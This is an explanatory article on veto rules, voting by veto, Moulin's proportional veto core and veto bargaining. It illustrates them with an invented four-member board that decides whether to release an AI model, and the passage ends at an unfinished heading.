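# Veto voting and how committees decide on approving AI deployments

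## What is a veto rule, and how does it differ from other ways of deciding?

A veto is the power to stop a decision without the power to make one. The word is Latin for "I forbid". In the Roman Republic, each of the two consuls could block the other, and the tribunes, who protected the common people, could stop the acts of magistrates and the decrees of the Senate. Today the US president can veto bills, and each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto resolutions. Everyday examples include a club that admits a newcomer only if nobody objects and a company that ships a product only once its lawyers agree.

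A veto rule is a decision rule that lets a participant block an outcome but not impose one. These rules matter to companies that develop AI models because someone has to decide whether to release each new model to the public, and on what terms. A release board is a committee that reviews an AI system before deployment, whether its decision is binding or advisory. A board where one doubtful member can stop a release works very differently from one where the doubters have to win a vote, but it is not always more cautious.

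### How many members must agree

The simplest way to describe a decision rule is by the number of votes it requires. In a body of n members, a proposed change passes if at least k vote for it; otherwise the status quo, meaning whatever holds when the body agrees on nothing, stays in force. Buchanan and Tullock, in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book, order all such rules from one that lets any single person act for the whole group to one that lets nobody act until everyone agrees. *Legitimacy of collective decisions* (2023) covers the upper half of that range. In a body of 2p + 1 members, simple majority requires p + 1 to prefer the new policy to the status quo, and stricter rules add one member at a time until all 2p + 1 must. The strictest is the unanimity rule, which gives each member a veto because a proposal passes only if every member accepts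 it.

When a committee of n members needs k approvals to pass a proposal, n − k + 1 refusals are enough to block it, because fewer than k members are then left to approve. Any group of at least that size is a blocking coalition. Each time k goes up by one, the smallest blocking coalition gets smaller by one member, and when k = n, one member can block the proposal alone.

The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states vote on laws, uses several points on this scale. According to the Council's *How does the Council vote?*, procedural matters need 14 states in favour, so 14 can block. Most legislation needs 15 states, so 13 can block. Those 15 must also represent at least 65% of the EU's population, which gives a smaller group of populous states a second way to stop a law. Foreign policy, enlargement and some tax questions need unanimity, so one state can block.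 The treaty text on EUR-Lex uses the term "blocking minority" for a group that can stop a qualified majority. It also raises the requirement to 72% of the members when the Council acts on a text that did not come from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief. If all 27 states vote, 20 must be in favour, so eight can block.

The "+ 1" in the formula is easy to leave out. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a scheme in which states vote on rules for AI chips and k of n votes are enough to pass one. It says a state needs n − k votes to block a rule by itself, but the correct number is n − k + 1. A parliament in the textbook *A look at power* shows why. Five parties hold 47, 46, 17, 16 and 2 of the 128 seats, and a bill needs 65 votes to pass. The second and third parties together have 63 seats, which is exactly n − k, but the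 other three have 65 and can pass a bill without them. The error doesn't affect the chip paper's main point, which is that a major state would insist on a blocking share because the others could otherwise pass rules that throttle the chips or models it mainly uses.

Some clubs may require slightly less than unanimity. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) describes a rule of "unanimity minus a constant", under which, for example, two black balls exclude a candidate but one does not. No member then has a veto alone, but any two can veto a candidate together. The evidence that anyone uses the rule is thin. The paper found no definitive case and cites only an unsourced remark in Wikipedia about larger Masonic lodges.

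A proposal can also fail when nobody holds a veto. *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules* (2026) models a parliament that needs two-thirds to act and varies the number of independent legislators. For some numbers of independents, the minority bloc can keep the vote below two-thirds by itself, so the majority party needs its consent. When independents far outnumber the parties, the bloc loses this veto, but the parliament still can't act. This deadlock looks the same from outside as one caused by a veto, but it happens because preferences are too scattered for anybody to put together two-thirds for anything.

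### Power to prevent and power to initiate

The sociologist James Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, proposed separate measures of a member's power to prevent action, a member's power to initiate it, and the whole body's power to act. Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices*, gives the formulas. If n members each vote yes or no, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of votes. If the proposal passes in w of them, the body's power to act is w/2ⁿ. If h of those w combinations would fail if one particular member switched from yes to no, her power to prevent action is h/w, the share of successes that depend on her. Her power to initiate action is h/(2ⁿ − w), the share of failures that she could have turned into successes.

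For a board of four, the formulas give these values:

| Votes needed (k) | Smallest blocking coalition | Board's power to act | One member's power to prevent | One member's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 15/16 | 1/15 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 11/16 | 3/11 | 3/5 |
| 3 (majority) | 2 | 5/16 | 3/5 | 3/11 |
| 4 (unanimity) | 1 | 1/16 | 1 | 1/15 |

The top row is the rule for a fire alarm, which anyone can set off and hardly anyone can prevent from going off. Leech takes this example from Coleman. The bottom row is unanimity, which gives each member complete power to prevent a decision but almost none to initiate one, so a veto holder is not a dictator. Leech's real-world example is the International Monetary Fund, whose voting system guarantees the United States a veto over certain important decisions but does not let it pass whatever it likes.

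These fractions isolate the effect of the voting rule by treating every combination of votes as equally likely. They do not predict that a board under unanimity will approve one proposal in sixteen, because colleagues who have seen the same test results will agree far more often than they would by chance. Coleman himself warned that an analysis of formal power does not predict behaviour.

### One proposal, or a list of options

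So far, members have voted yes or no on a single proposal, and a veto has left the status quo in place. The outcome then depends largely on who picks the proposal (the agenda setter) and whose agreement a change requires (the veto players).

In another use of the veto, called voting by veto, members start from a list of options and strike the ones they cannot accept until one is left. Each strike removes only one option, so the group ends up with something from the list as long as there are fewer strikes than options. The status quo may be on the list, and members can strike it too.

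A member with one strike can always eliminate her worst option, but she can't block the whole decision. *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation* (Kondratev and Ianovski, 2024) states the underlying principle that a coalition with x% of the voters should be able to block roughly x% of the outcomes. The paper contrasts this with the majority principle, which gives 51% of the voters all the power and the other 49% none. Requiring unanimity on a single proposal gives a minority more than its proportional share of power, since one member can block every change, whether the group has four members or four hundred.

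### Vetoes that bind, and vetoes that don't quite

People use "veto" for powers of very different strength. A binding veto is final if no one can set it aside, as when a permanent member of the Security Council votes against a resolution on a matter of substance. Other vetoes are subject to an override, which is the power of another person or body to set aside a block or an approval. The US Congress can override the president by a two-thirds vote in each house, but this is hard to do. Coleman estimated that the override contributes only about 6.6% of the country's total formal power to pass laws. Other overrides are very easy. If a chief executive can set aside a release board's refusal the same afternoon, without giving reasons, the board has something close to an advisory power, which is the right to state a view that the decision-maker is free to ignore.

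Advice can influence a decision even when the adviser has no vote. In the EU, the ambassadors who prepare the ministers' meetings cannot vote on laws, but they can say how their ministers intend to vote. According to the Council of the European Union, this "indicative vote" helps the chair judge whether a decision is ready. An adviser who objects early may also change what others propose.

A power to delay is weaker than a veto but stronger than a power to advise. Britain's House of Lords, the unelected chamber of Parliament, could in effect stop bills outright until 1911. According to the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts*, an act of that year instead let the Lords delay most bills for up to two parliamentary sessions, and an act of 1949 cut this to one year. The elected House of Commons must pass essentially the same bill in two successive sessions to override the Lords, which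 in practice takes at least 13 months. The Lords kept a full veto over bills to extend a parliament beyond its five-year maximum.

Apart from bills on tax and spending, which follow a faster track, the Commons has used this route for only seven bills. Its effect is larger than that count suggests, because the Lords see little point in defeating a government bill that can come back the next year, as the Institute for Government points out. On three occasions they gave way when a bill did come back. The effect of a delay also depends on how quickly the matter becomes outdated. Delaying a product for a year is nearly the same as vetoing it if rivals will overtake it within months.

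Written rules often need to specify how abstentions count. Under the EU's unanimity rule, an abstention does not prevent a decision, so "unanimous" means that no state votes against. The 15-state rule counts only votes in favour, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. A release board likewise has to decide how to treat a member who is on leave or has not finished reading the test report.

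### Why the status quo matters

*Adventures in consensus* (Bruenig, 2013), a blog post, describes an Occupy encampment that decided by unanimous consent. Someone proposed a ban on smoking inside the camp, and smokers blocked it. But the group had never agreed to allow smoking either, and a proposal to allow it would also have been blocked. Since neither proposal could get unanimous consent, the default determined whether people could smoke, and the group had never voted on that default.

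The same thing happens with an AI model, except that the status quo changes when the model is released. Before release, the public does not have the model, and under unanimity any member can block a proposal to release it. Suppose all members agree to release it, and a month later the safety team finds a serious flaw. The status quo is now a model in service, and any member can block a proposal to withdraw it, including the one whose sales depend on it. Under the same rule, a safety member who could have stopped the release alone now needs everyone else's agreement to undo it.

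Whether unanimity protects people therefore depends on what one counts as harm. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that every other rule forces some minority to accept actions it cannot prevent or claim compensation for. If reaching agreement took no time or effort, they say, a rational person would always choose unanimity. They do not think unanimity would block all change, because those who gain from a change could pay those who lose. They argue for weaker rules because bargaining takes time and effort.

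Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, argues that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible. The protest camp supports his argument, since someone there was going to live under a smoking rule they had not accepted. McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, goes further and claims that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any stricter rule, because it makes a bad outcome easiest to overturn. His argument is strongest for people whom the present arrangement already hurts, while those who are content with it and fear the next proposal have better reason to side with Buchanan and Tullock. A release board has members in both positions, and some of them switch when the model's release changes the present arrangement.

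### A board of four

Take an AI company that has finished training a new model. Its release board has four members, from Product, Safety, Security and Legal, and five options:

- **F**: full release to the public
- **A**: release with added safeguards
- **T**: access for trusted partners only
- **D**: delay for more tests
- **N**: no release, which is the status quo

D and N both keep the model from the public for now. The difference is that D commits the company to further tests and a fresh decision, while N is simply what remains if the board agrees on nothing. The company and its board are invented, and the members rank the options as follows:

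| Member | Best | Second | Third | Fourth | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | F | A | T | D | N |
| Safety | T | D | A | N | F |
| Security | T | A | D | N | F |
| Legal | A | T | D | F | N |

The Product member ranks the options by how many people would get the model and how soon. The Safety member would most like to release it to a small circle of trusted users. Her second choice is more tests before any wider release, and her third is a public release with safeguards. She would rather shelve the model than allow an unrestricted release. The Security member agrees with her about the best option and the two worst, but he prefers a public release with safeguards to more tests. The Legal member likes a public release with safeguards best. He has little enthusiasm for an unrestricted release but, like Product and unlike the other two, he prefers it to shelving the model.

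The rankings don't show how strongly anyone feels. The table would look the same whether Safety considered a full release a catastrophe or merely a mistake.

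## Which option is left when members strike the ones they dislike?

The economist Dennis Mueller introduced voting by veto in 1978 as a way for a group to choose how much to spend on public goods. Each of the n members proposes one option, which together with the status quo makes n + 1 options. A lottery then sets the order in which members each strike one option. The option left is the group's decision.

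Ianovski and Kondratev write in *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) that Mueller wanted to protect individuals from unfair treatment by letting each member strike her worst option, even if that is the status quo.

### The board strikes its list

The example board has four members and five options, so one option is left after each member strikes one. The options, taken as given, are full release (F), release with safeguards (A), trusted partners only (T), delay for tests (D) and no release (N). Suppose that each member strikes sincerely, meaning that she removes the remaining option she likes least.

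| Turn | One order | Strikes | Reverse order | Strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Product | N | Legal | N |
| 2 | Safety | F | Security | F |
| 3 | Security | D | Safety | A |
| 4 | Legal | T | Product | D |
| Left on the list | | **A** | | **T** |

The same people with the same opinions release the model to the public with safeguards in one case and give it only to trusted partners in the other. The four members can strike in 24 orders. T wins in 16 of them, A wins in the other 8, and F, D and N never win. A wins only if Safety strikes first or second and either Product or Legal strikes last. If the order is drawn at random, T therefore has a two-thirds chance of winning.

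Some of this arbitrariness is unavoidable. Product and Legal prefer A to T, while Safety and Security prefer T to A, so the board is evenly split. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2023) gives the example of two voters who rank two options in opposite ways. Any rule that names a single winner in that case has to favour one of the voters or one of the options. On the board, the order of striking breaks the tie, as a coin toss would.

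### Striking with an eye on the others

A member can sometimes get a better result by not striking sincerely. In the first order, Safety struck F and the board ended at A, her third choice. If she had struck A instead, Security would have struck F, Legal would have struck D, and T, her favourite, would have won. To get that result, she has to leave F, the unrestricted release she ranks last, on the list and trust her two colleagues to remove it.

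If all four members know each other's rankings and think this way, the outcome can be worked out from the last turn backwards, a method known as backward induction:

- Legal strikes last and chooses between whichever two options remain. N is his worst, so N cannot win.
- Security strikes just before him. With N out of the running, the worst of the other four for Security is F. He can always strike it and end up with something better, so F cannot win either.
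- Safety strikes second. Of A, T and D, she likes A least, and by the same reasoning she can always prevent it.
- Product strikes first and is really choosing between T and D. Product prefers T, and gets it by striking D.

The outcome is T, whereas sincere members striking in the same order ended at A. The members strike D, A, F and N, and each strikes the option they would strike sincerely if the order were reversed.

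In general, when there is one more option than there are members, and everyone's strict ranking is common knowledge, strategic members reach the option that sincere members would reach in the reverse order. The last member's worst option can't win, nor can the worst of the remaining options for the member before her, and so on back to the first member. This eliminates the same options as sincere striking in the reverse order. Strategic play in the reverse order therefore leads the board to A. Since every order has a reverse, the lottery still gives T a two-thirds chance when everyone is strategic. Ianovski and Kondratev cite theorems by Bezalel Peleg and Hervé Moulin that connect strategic and sincere outcomes in more general versions of the procedure.

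The calculation depends heavily on members knowing what the others want. If Safety misjudged both Security and Legal, her strategic strike could leave the board with a full release. A member who is unsure what her colleagues want, and who finds one option much worse than the rest, has good reason to strike that option and accept a worse compromise.

### The proportional veto core

In 1981, Moulin extended the analysis from individuals to groups that pool their strikes. His proportional veto core is the set of options left when every group may block a share of the options slightly below its share of the members.

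With m options and n members, a group S can block

⌈m|S|/n⌉ − 1

options, where |S| is the size of the group and the brackets mean rounding up. S blocks a particular option c if two things hold for some set of options B:

1. every member of S prefers every option in B to c;
2. m − |B| is no larger than the number of options S can block.

Under the second condition, the group has enough strikes to remove everything outside B, so it can force the outcome into B. All its members prefer any such outcome to c, by the first condition. The core is the set of options that no group blocks.

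The board has m = 5 options and n = 4 members, so under the formula a group can block as many options as it has members. Product and Legal can each block N, and Safety and Security can each block F. No single member can block D, because nobody ranks it last. But Product, Security and Legal all prefer both A and T to D. With B = {A, T}, they need to block 5 − 2 = 3 options, which three members can do. So D is blocked, even though Safety ranks it second.

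A and T both survive, so the core is {A, T}. T is the only option that Safety and Security both prefer to A. To block A, they would have to remove the other four options, but they can remove only two. Product and Legal have the same problem if they try to block T in favour of A.

These are also the two options that sincere striking produced across the 24 orders. The match follows from a theorem, recalled in *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (Peters, 2023), that an option belongs to the core exactly when some order of striking can elect it.

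One half of that theorem explains why the core is never empty. With n + 1 options, sincere striking always leaves one. Suppose it left an option c that a group S could block through a set B. Every member of S prefers every option in B to c, so while c is on the list, none of them strikes an option in B. Their |S| strikes therefore all fall on options outside B other than c. But S can block c only if there are at most |S| options outside B, including c itself. That leaves at most |S| − 1 options for |S| strikes, which is impossible. So whatever sincere striking leaves is in the core.

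For other numbers of options, Moulin replaced strikes with tokens. Each member gets several tokens, and each option has several copies. Members use each token to remove one copy of the remaining option they like least. A board of four with six options could use 13 tokens per member and nine copies of each option. The 52 tokens remove all but two of the 54 copies, and any option with a copy left wins.

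Moulin also proved that, among rules that give equal veto power to groups of equal size and never block every option, his produces the smallest core. Giving groups more veto power would, for some set of rankings, block every option.

#### Finding the core

Checking every group would find the core, but twenty members form more than a million groups. Ianovski and Kondratev found a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the numbers of members and options. It treats the members' tokens as a flow through a network and computes how many can reach options that their holders like less than c.

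When there is one more option than members, the test is easy to do by hand. An option is in the core if each member can be paired with a different option that she likes less. For A, one such pairing is Product with T, Safety with F, Security with D, and Legal with N. No such pairing exists for D, because the only options that Product, Security or Legal like less than D are N and F, which are too few for three members.

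The core can be large. Ianovski and Kondratev measured its size using randomly generated rankings. With four voters and five options, it contained 35% of the options on average, or a little under two. With four voters and four options, it contained 66%. As the number of voters grows and the number of options stays fixed, the average approaches half the options. A committee that adopts the core as its rule will usually need another way to choose among the options in it.

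#### What a minority is guaranteed

The core excludes any option that more than n/m voters rank last. For the board n/m is 4/5, so a single member can exclude an option by ranking it last. The rule gives each member a personal veto only when there are more options than members. With four members and four options, one member can block ⌈4/4⌉ − 1 = 0 options and needs an ally to block one. On a committee of ten choosing among five options, blocking one takes three members.

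Voters who all rank the same options at the bottom can exclude them if the group's share of the voters is larger than those options' share of the list, so larger minorities can exclude more options. The core also never contains an option if every voter prefers the same alternative to it.

### Is it the least objectionable option?

People often recommend striking to find the option that members object to least. This is roughly right if objecting to an option means ranking it last, but misleading if objecting means anything broader.

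Ianovski and Kondratev start with 100 people and three options. Sixty rank them a, b, c, and forty rank them b, c, a. Under majority rule, a wins. Under the proportional veto rule, the forty can block ⌈3 × 40/100⌉ − 1 = 1 option, and they block a. All 100 people prefer b to c, so c is blocked too, and b is the only option left in the core. The rule excludes the favourite of 60% of the voters because the other 40% rank it last. If the minority had only 33 people, it could block nothing, and a would stay in the core.

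Whether this is a good result depends on the decision. If the options are meeting times, b lets everyone attend, while a leaves the hall half empty. Ianovski and Kondratev note that if the options are candidates for president, 60% of the public would constantly challenge b's initiatives.

A second example, from Kondratev and Ianovski, is harder for the "least objectionable" reading. Five voters rank six options from best to worst:

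| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | c, b, d, e, a, f |
| 2 | c, b, f, a, d, e |
| 3 | c, f, d, e, a, b |
| 4 | b, f, a, d, e, c |
| 5 | b, f, a, d, e, c |

Three of the five voters rank c first, but voters 4 and 5 rank it last, so it is eliminated. Of the six options, only a is in the core, though no voter ranks it first or second. Judged by how far down the voters place each option, d is less objectionable than a. Both have two third places, but d has two fourth places and one fifth, while a has one fourth place and two fifth places. Option d loses because voters 2, 4 and 5 all prefer b, f and a to it, and together they have just enough strikes to remove the other three options.

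The core contains the options against which no group can raise a large enough common objection. To raise one, a group's members must agree on what they would rather have. The options in the core are not necessarily the ones with the mildest objections. The procedure uses only rankings, so Safety's strike against F counts the same however strongly she feels about it.

#### The list matters

Kondratev and Ianovski also add a seventh option, g, that all five voters rank last. The core grows from {a} to {a, b, f} because g uses up strikes. Voter 3 could previously block b, her worst option, by herself. Now g is below b, so she would have to remove two options to escape b, and she can still remove only one. Voter 1 loses the power to block f in the same way.

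On the example board, someone who wanted T could leave A off the list, because the core of the remaining four options is {T}. If T were left off instead, the core would be {A, D}, and the delay that three members had blocked would be possible again. Mueller's procedure limits this power over the list because each member adds an option of her own, but a committee that receives its list from an outsider lacks this safeguard.

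Padding the list is less effective than it looks. Suppose Product splits full release into several versions that differ only trivially, and everyone ranks them next to each other. Three of the four members prefer A, T and D to all of these versions. Those three can block every version as long as A, T and D make up more than a quarter of the list. With seven versions of full release there are eleven options, and the three can still block them all. With eight versions there are twelve options, so A, T and D make up exactly a quarter of the list, and the best version of full release enters the core.

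#### What protecting minorities can cost everyone else

Metric distortion is one way to measure how bad the outcome of a veto can be. It represents voters and options as points in a space, where a greater distance means stronger dislike. A voting rule uses only the voters' rankings, not the distances, so it may choose an option whose total distance from the voters is greater than necessary. Metric distortion is the worst possible ratio between that total and the total for the best available option. No rule that uses only rankings and no randomness can guarantee a ratio below 3.

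Kizilkaya and Kempe explain that a simple striking rule achieves that bound. Each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. Each voter in turn then removes one point from their least favorite option that still has points. The last option to run out of points wins. Popular options can therefore survive more strikes under this rule, whereas every option starts with the same protection under Moulin's. Whether a striking rule serves the majority badly depends on how much protection it gives each option at the start, not on the strikes alone.

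*k-ApprovalVeto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) connects the two with a family of rules. Each voter approves her k favourite options, giving each a point, and then casts k vetoes. Each veto takes a point from the option she ranks lowest among those still in the race. If that option has no points left to take, it drops out and the veto moves up to the next one. With k = 1, this is essentially the rule just described, apart from ties. With k = m, the possible winners are exactly the proportional veto core.

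The distortion of these rules is 2·min(k + 1, m) − 1, where m is the number of options. With five options, that is 3 for k = 1, 5 for k = 2, 7 for k = 3, and 9 for k = 4 or 5. In return for the higher distortion, a larger k protects smaller minorities. A group that ranks the same s options at the bottom can be sure of excluding them if its share of the voters is greater than s/k. To be sure of excluding a single option it ranks last, a group therefore needs more than half of the voters when k = 2, but only more than a fifth when k = 5.

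These are worst cases, and an ordinary committee may lose much less. If one looks only at the voter furthest from the chosen option, the bound is 3 for every k. By that measure, a stronger veto gives the worst-placed voter no better guarantee, although protecting such voters is the reason for having it. Kizilkaya and Kempe leave this mismatch as an open question.

### Striking at the same time

A committee can avoid arguing about the order if everyone strikes at once, but members may then waste strikes on the same option. If the board members all struck sincerely and simultaneously, Product and Legal would both strike N, and Safety and Security would both strike F, leaving A, T and D. A random draw among these would choose D one time in three, although three of the four members prefer both A and T to D.

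Kirneva and Núñez (2021), in *Voting by Simultaneous Vetoes*, show that members who know each other's rankings can do better. In their procedure, members strike at the same time, with one fewer veto in total than there are options, and chance decides if more than one option survives. In an equilibrium, no member would want to change their own strikes given what the others do. No two members strike the same option in any equilibrium, so exactly one option is left. The possible winners are the options that could be left if members struck sincerely in turn, under some order. For the board, that means A or T.

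The pairing test shows why such a combination is an equilibrium. Suppose Product strikes D, Safety A, Security F and Legal N, which leaves T. Each member has struck an option they like less than T. Legal would prefer A, but Safety has struck it. If Legal moved his strike from N to T, only N would be left, and if he moved it to any other option, N could win the draw. Kirneva and Núñez prove that in such an equilibrium, even groups of members who talk to each other and change their strikes together cannot gain by doing so.

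Their result does not show which equilibrium the board will reach. Safety and Security prefer the one that ends at T, while Product and Legal prefer the one that ends at A. If each pair plays for the equilibrium it prefers, strikes may overlap again. The assumption that members know each other's full rankings is also strong, though Kirneva and Núñez consider it reasonable for small committees.

Ianovski and Kondratev offer a procedure that needs no order and no guesswork, provided that members report their rankings honestly. In "veto by consumption", every option starts with the same amount of substance, and all members eat at the same speed, each starting with her worst option and moving up to the next one left when it is gone. The last option to disappear wins, and it is always in the core. On the example board, Product and Legal eat N while Safety and Security eat F, and both are gone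 after half a unit of time. Then Product, Security and Legal eat D while Safety alone starts on A. By the time D is gone, A has lost a third of its substance. Two members then eat A and two eat T, so A runs out first and T wins. The tie between A and T breaks in T's favor because Safety ranks A lower than anyone ranks T.

### Yes-or-no ballots and several winners

Ranking every option is a lot to ask, and many groups instead let each member tick the options she can accept. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025), in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, warn against turning these ticks into rankings and applying Moulin's rule. Suppose three voters choose among *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The first approves *b* and *c*, the second *b* and *d*, and the third *c* and *d*. If each voter's ranking is filled in with her two approved options first, then *a*, then the remaining option,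 the three voters veto *d*, *c* and *b*. The winner is *a*, the only option that nobody approves.

Halpern and colleagues instead link a group's power to how flexible its members are. If each member of a group approves at least a share s of the options, and the group makes up more than 1 − s of the voters, at least one member should approve the winner. They prove that no rule can guarantee more than this for every s, and that one scoring rule, which gives extra weight to voters who approve more options, achieves it. Ordinary approval voting, where the option with the most approvals wins, guarantees this only for groups that exceed 1/(1 + s) of the voters.

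If every member of a four-person board approves at least three of five options, s is 0.6. The better rule then guarantees that at least one of any two members approves the result, while ordinary approval voting guarantees this only for groups of three. The better rule also gives members a reason to approve more options, because a member who accepts only her favourite gets little protection. The guarantee covers only one member of each group, though, so the others may not approve the result.

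Sometimes a group has to choose several options that will all apply to everyone. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) gives the example of a university department adopting ten binding guidelines for supervising doctoral students. Liking three of the guidelines is little comfort to a member who finds the other seven intolerable. The paper's version of the core limits how many disliked options a group has to accept. With five options and two places, suppose a majority ranks y₁ and y₂ above x₁ and x₂. The majority can remove the fifth option and one of the x's, so at least one of the x's must stay out.

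Aziz and colleagues prove that some selection always satisfies their condition. A group can easily find one by picking an option from Moulin's core, taking it off the list, and repeating until all the places are full. Checking a selection that someone else has made is much harder. This problem is coNP-complete, and no known method for solving it stays fast as the committee and the list grow. A group that wants the guarantee should therefore build its selection with the repeated procedure rather than audit the result afterwards. For small committees with short lists, the difficulty hardly matters.

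### What people do in the laboratory

No real group has ever used Mueller's procedure to make a decision, according to DFG's *Voting by Veto* (2019), the final report of a project that Germany's national research foundation supported. The evidence on how people use the procedure comes from laboratories, including several series of experiments that the project ran with more than 900 participants.

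Sauermann and Beckmann (2019), in *The influence of group size on distributional fairness under voting by veto*, tested whether group size matters by having groups of different sizes divide a sum of money by Mueller's procedure. In theory, two people should end up with a very unequal division. Each can propose to keep nearly everything and offer the other a token amount, because the status quo gives them both nothing. Whoever strikes first removes the other's proposal, and the other then has to strike the status quo. In larger groups, more people want to strike a greedy proposal, so fairer proposals should do better. Sauermann and Beckmann found that larger groups did choose more equal divisions. Some groups also chose an option when another would have made someone better off and nobody worse off, which would not happen if members struck carefully and purely out of self-interest. They suggest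 that a mixture of self-interest, reciprocity and fairness explains what people did.

If members can talk to each other, a majority can in theory coordinate against the rest. Suppose three of five members agree to share 100 points among themselves, and each proposes a division of that kind. They use their three strikes to remove the other two members' proposals and the status quo, which leaves only their own three proposals. The other two members can strike only two of these, and since all three give them nothing, their vetoes don't help them.

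A laboratory experiment in Cologne in 2017 and 2018 tested this with 410 people, almost all students. Groups of five used Mueller's procedure to divide 100 points fifteen times, with the same members throughout. The computer added a sixth option that gave everyone zero and drew the order of striking at random. Some groups could not communicate, some had a chat that all five members could read, and some had both this chat and private messages to members they chose.

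| | No chat | Public chat | Private messages allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 18 | 23 | 41 |
| Decisions | 270 | 345 | 615 |
| Equal split | 83.7% | 89.3% | 72.4% |
| Three members took at least 30 points each | 1.9% | 0% | 21.3% |

Equal division was the most common result everywhere, and the zero option almost never won. But where members could write to each other privately, 13 of the 41 groups formed a majority that excluded the other two members, and these majorities lasted 8.5 rounds on average. Of the messages about the decision, 88% of those sent to the whole group were about fairness and including everyone, while more than 90% of those sent to one or two people were about forming a coalition and excluding others.

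When people divide points, one person's gain is always another's loss, but members of a real committee often share some aims. The finding is still relevant to any group whose members write the list of options. A veto over individual options protects a minority only if the list includes one they can accept.

Among participants in the DFG project, 89% said the procedure was not too complicated, 65% were satisfied with the outcomes, and 55% thought it led to fair decisions. Only 33% thought the procedure could work outside the laboratory.

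Other forms of striking are used in practice. When a union and an employer need an arbitrator, an agency often sends them an odd number of names. Each side secretly strikes just under half of the names and ranks the rest. Among the candidates neither side struck, the one with the best combined rank gets the job. *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2014) calls this procedure veto-rank and finds problems with it in theory and in the laboratory.

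Veto-rank works well if both sides are honest, because neither gets an arbitrator below the middle of its list and no other name would suit both better. But a side may do better by being dishonest. In one example, the union ranks five arbitrators V, W, X, Y, Z and the employer ranks them Y, X, W, V, Z. If both are honest, the union strikes Y and Z, the employer strikes V and Z, and a coin toss decides between W and X. The union can do better by leaving Z for the employer to strike and striking X and Y itself, so that only W remains. The employer can likewise strike V and W. If both do this, only Z is left, which both rank last.

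de Clippel and colleagues prove that no procedure in which the two sides move simultaneously can avoid such problems for every pair of rankings. They propose taking turns: one side picks a shortlist of just over half the names, and the other chooses the arbitrator from it. In the example, the union would list V, W and Z, and the employer would take W. If the employer drew up the list, it would name X, Y and Z, and the union would take X. Moving first is an advantage here, but Z can't win, and neither side has to think more than one step ahead.

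Their laboratory experiment compared the two procedures under several sets of rankings, with real stakes. Under veto-rank, participants departed from honest answers in most cases, and strategic motives explained a significant share of these departures. Many did not rank their favourite first when it was the other side's worst option and so had little chance of being chosen. Shortlisting performed better. An earlier analysis of New Jersey cases from 1980, in which each side received seven names, had found no evidence of strategic play. But it assumed that even a strategic party always ranks its true favourite first, which the laboratory results contradict. A committee's strikes and rankings may therefore be poor evidence of what its members think.

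## When does the power to block end in deadlock, and when in a deal?

A board that votes yes or no on one proposal at a time can end up with an option that hardly anyone wants. Under unanimity, the example board cannot approve a full release (F), because Safety and Security both prefer no release (N). If F is the only proposal anyone makes, the outcome is N, which is the last choice of Product and Legal and the next-to-last choice of Safety and Security.

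The vetoes alone don't explain this result. All four members prefer each of a release with safeguards (A), access for trusted partners (T) and a delay for tests (D) to N, so any of these would pass unanimously. Suppose one member may make a single final offer, and N remains in force if anyone refuses. Product would like to offer F but knows it would fail, so Product would offer A. Legal would also offer A, his favourite. Safety and Security would each offer T. The public therefore gets the model only if Product or Legal writes the proposal.

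### What the proposer can get

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed final offers of this kind in 1978. In their model, the options lie on a line, and each side prefers points closer to its own ideal. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) uses a version in which the status quo is 0, the responder's ideal point is a positive number r, and the proposer's ideal point is more than 2r. The responder gains from any policy between 0 and 2r, because these are closer to r than 0 is. The proposer therefore offers 2r, or slightly less, and the responder is little or no better off than if she had refused.

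If the status quo is 0 and the responder's ideal point is 3, she accepts anything up to 6. If the status quo were 2, she would accept nothing above 4. With an ideal point r and a status quo s below it, she accepts offers up to 2r − s. The worse the status quo is for her, the further past her ideal point the proposer can move the policy.

Ali, Kartik and Kleiner note in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) that no vetoes occur when the proposer knows exactly what the responder will accept. The power to veto still matters, because the proposer would have chosen something more extreme without it. A committee's record may therefore contain no vetoes either because nobody can block proposals or because everyone drafts proposals that the blockers will accept.

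In laboratory experiments, people use this power less ruthlessly than the theory predicts. In a 1984 study by Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller, members who controlled the agenda got better outcomes than they would have under an open agenda, but offered their colleagues significantly more than the minimum. The groups could discuss and haggle at length, which may have helped the others resist. Complexity can also weaken a proposer's advantage. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) found that proposers moved towards equal splits as it became harder to tell who was in a weak position. Much of the change came from the other members, who began to give fairness substantial weight.

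Vetoes do happen when the proposer is unsure what the other side will accept. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) models one remedy, in which the proposer offers a menu and the veto player picks one item or rejects them all. When the risk of a veto is large, the proposer may do best by offering every option, and the veto player then often gets her favourite. On the example board, a Product member who doubted that A would pass could offer Safety a choice between A and T.

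A proposer may also try again after a veto. When President Obama vetoed one bill, he told Congress that he would sign it if they addressed his concerns. Ali and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, when both sides are patient, a proposer who makes repeated offers does almost as well as one who can commit to future offers in advance. In a well-known economic model of sales, by contrast, the seller loses all bargaining power if buyers are patient and expect the price to fall, because they can refuse and wait for a better offer. The results differ because every buyer wants a lower price, while veto players with different ideal points don't all want policy to move the same way.

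### More than one veto player

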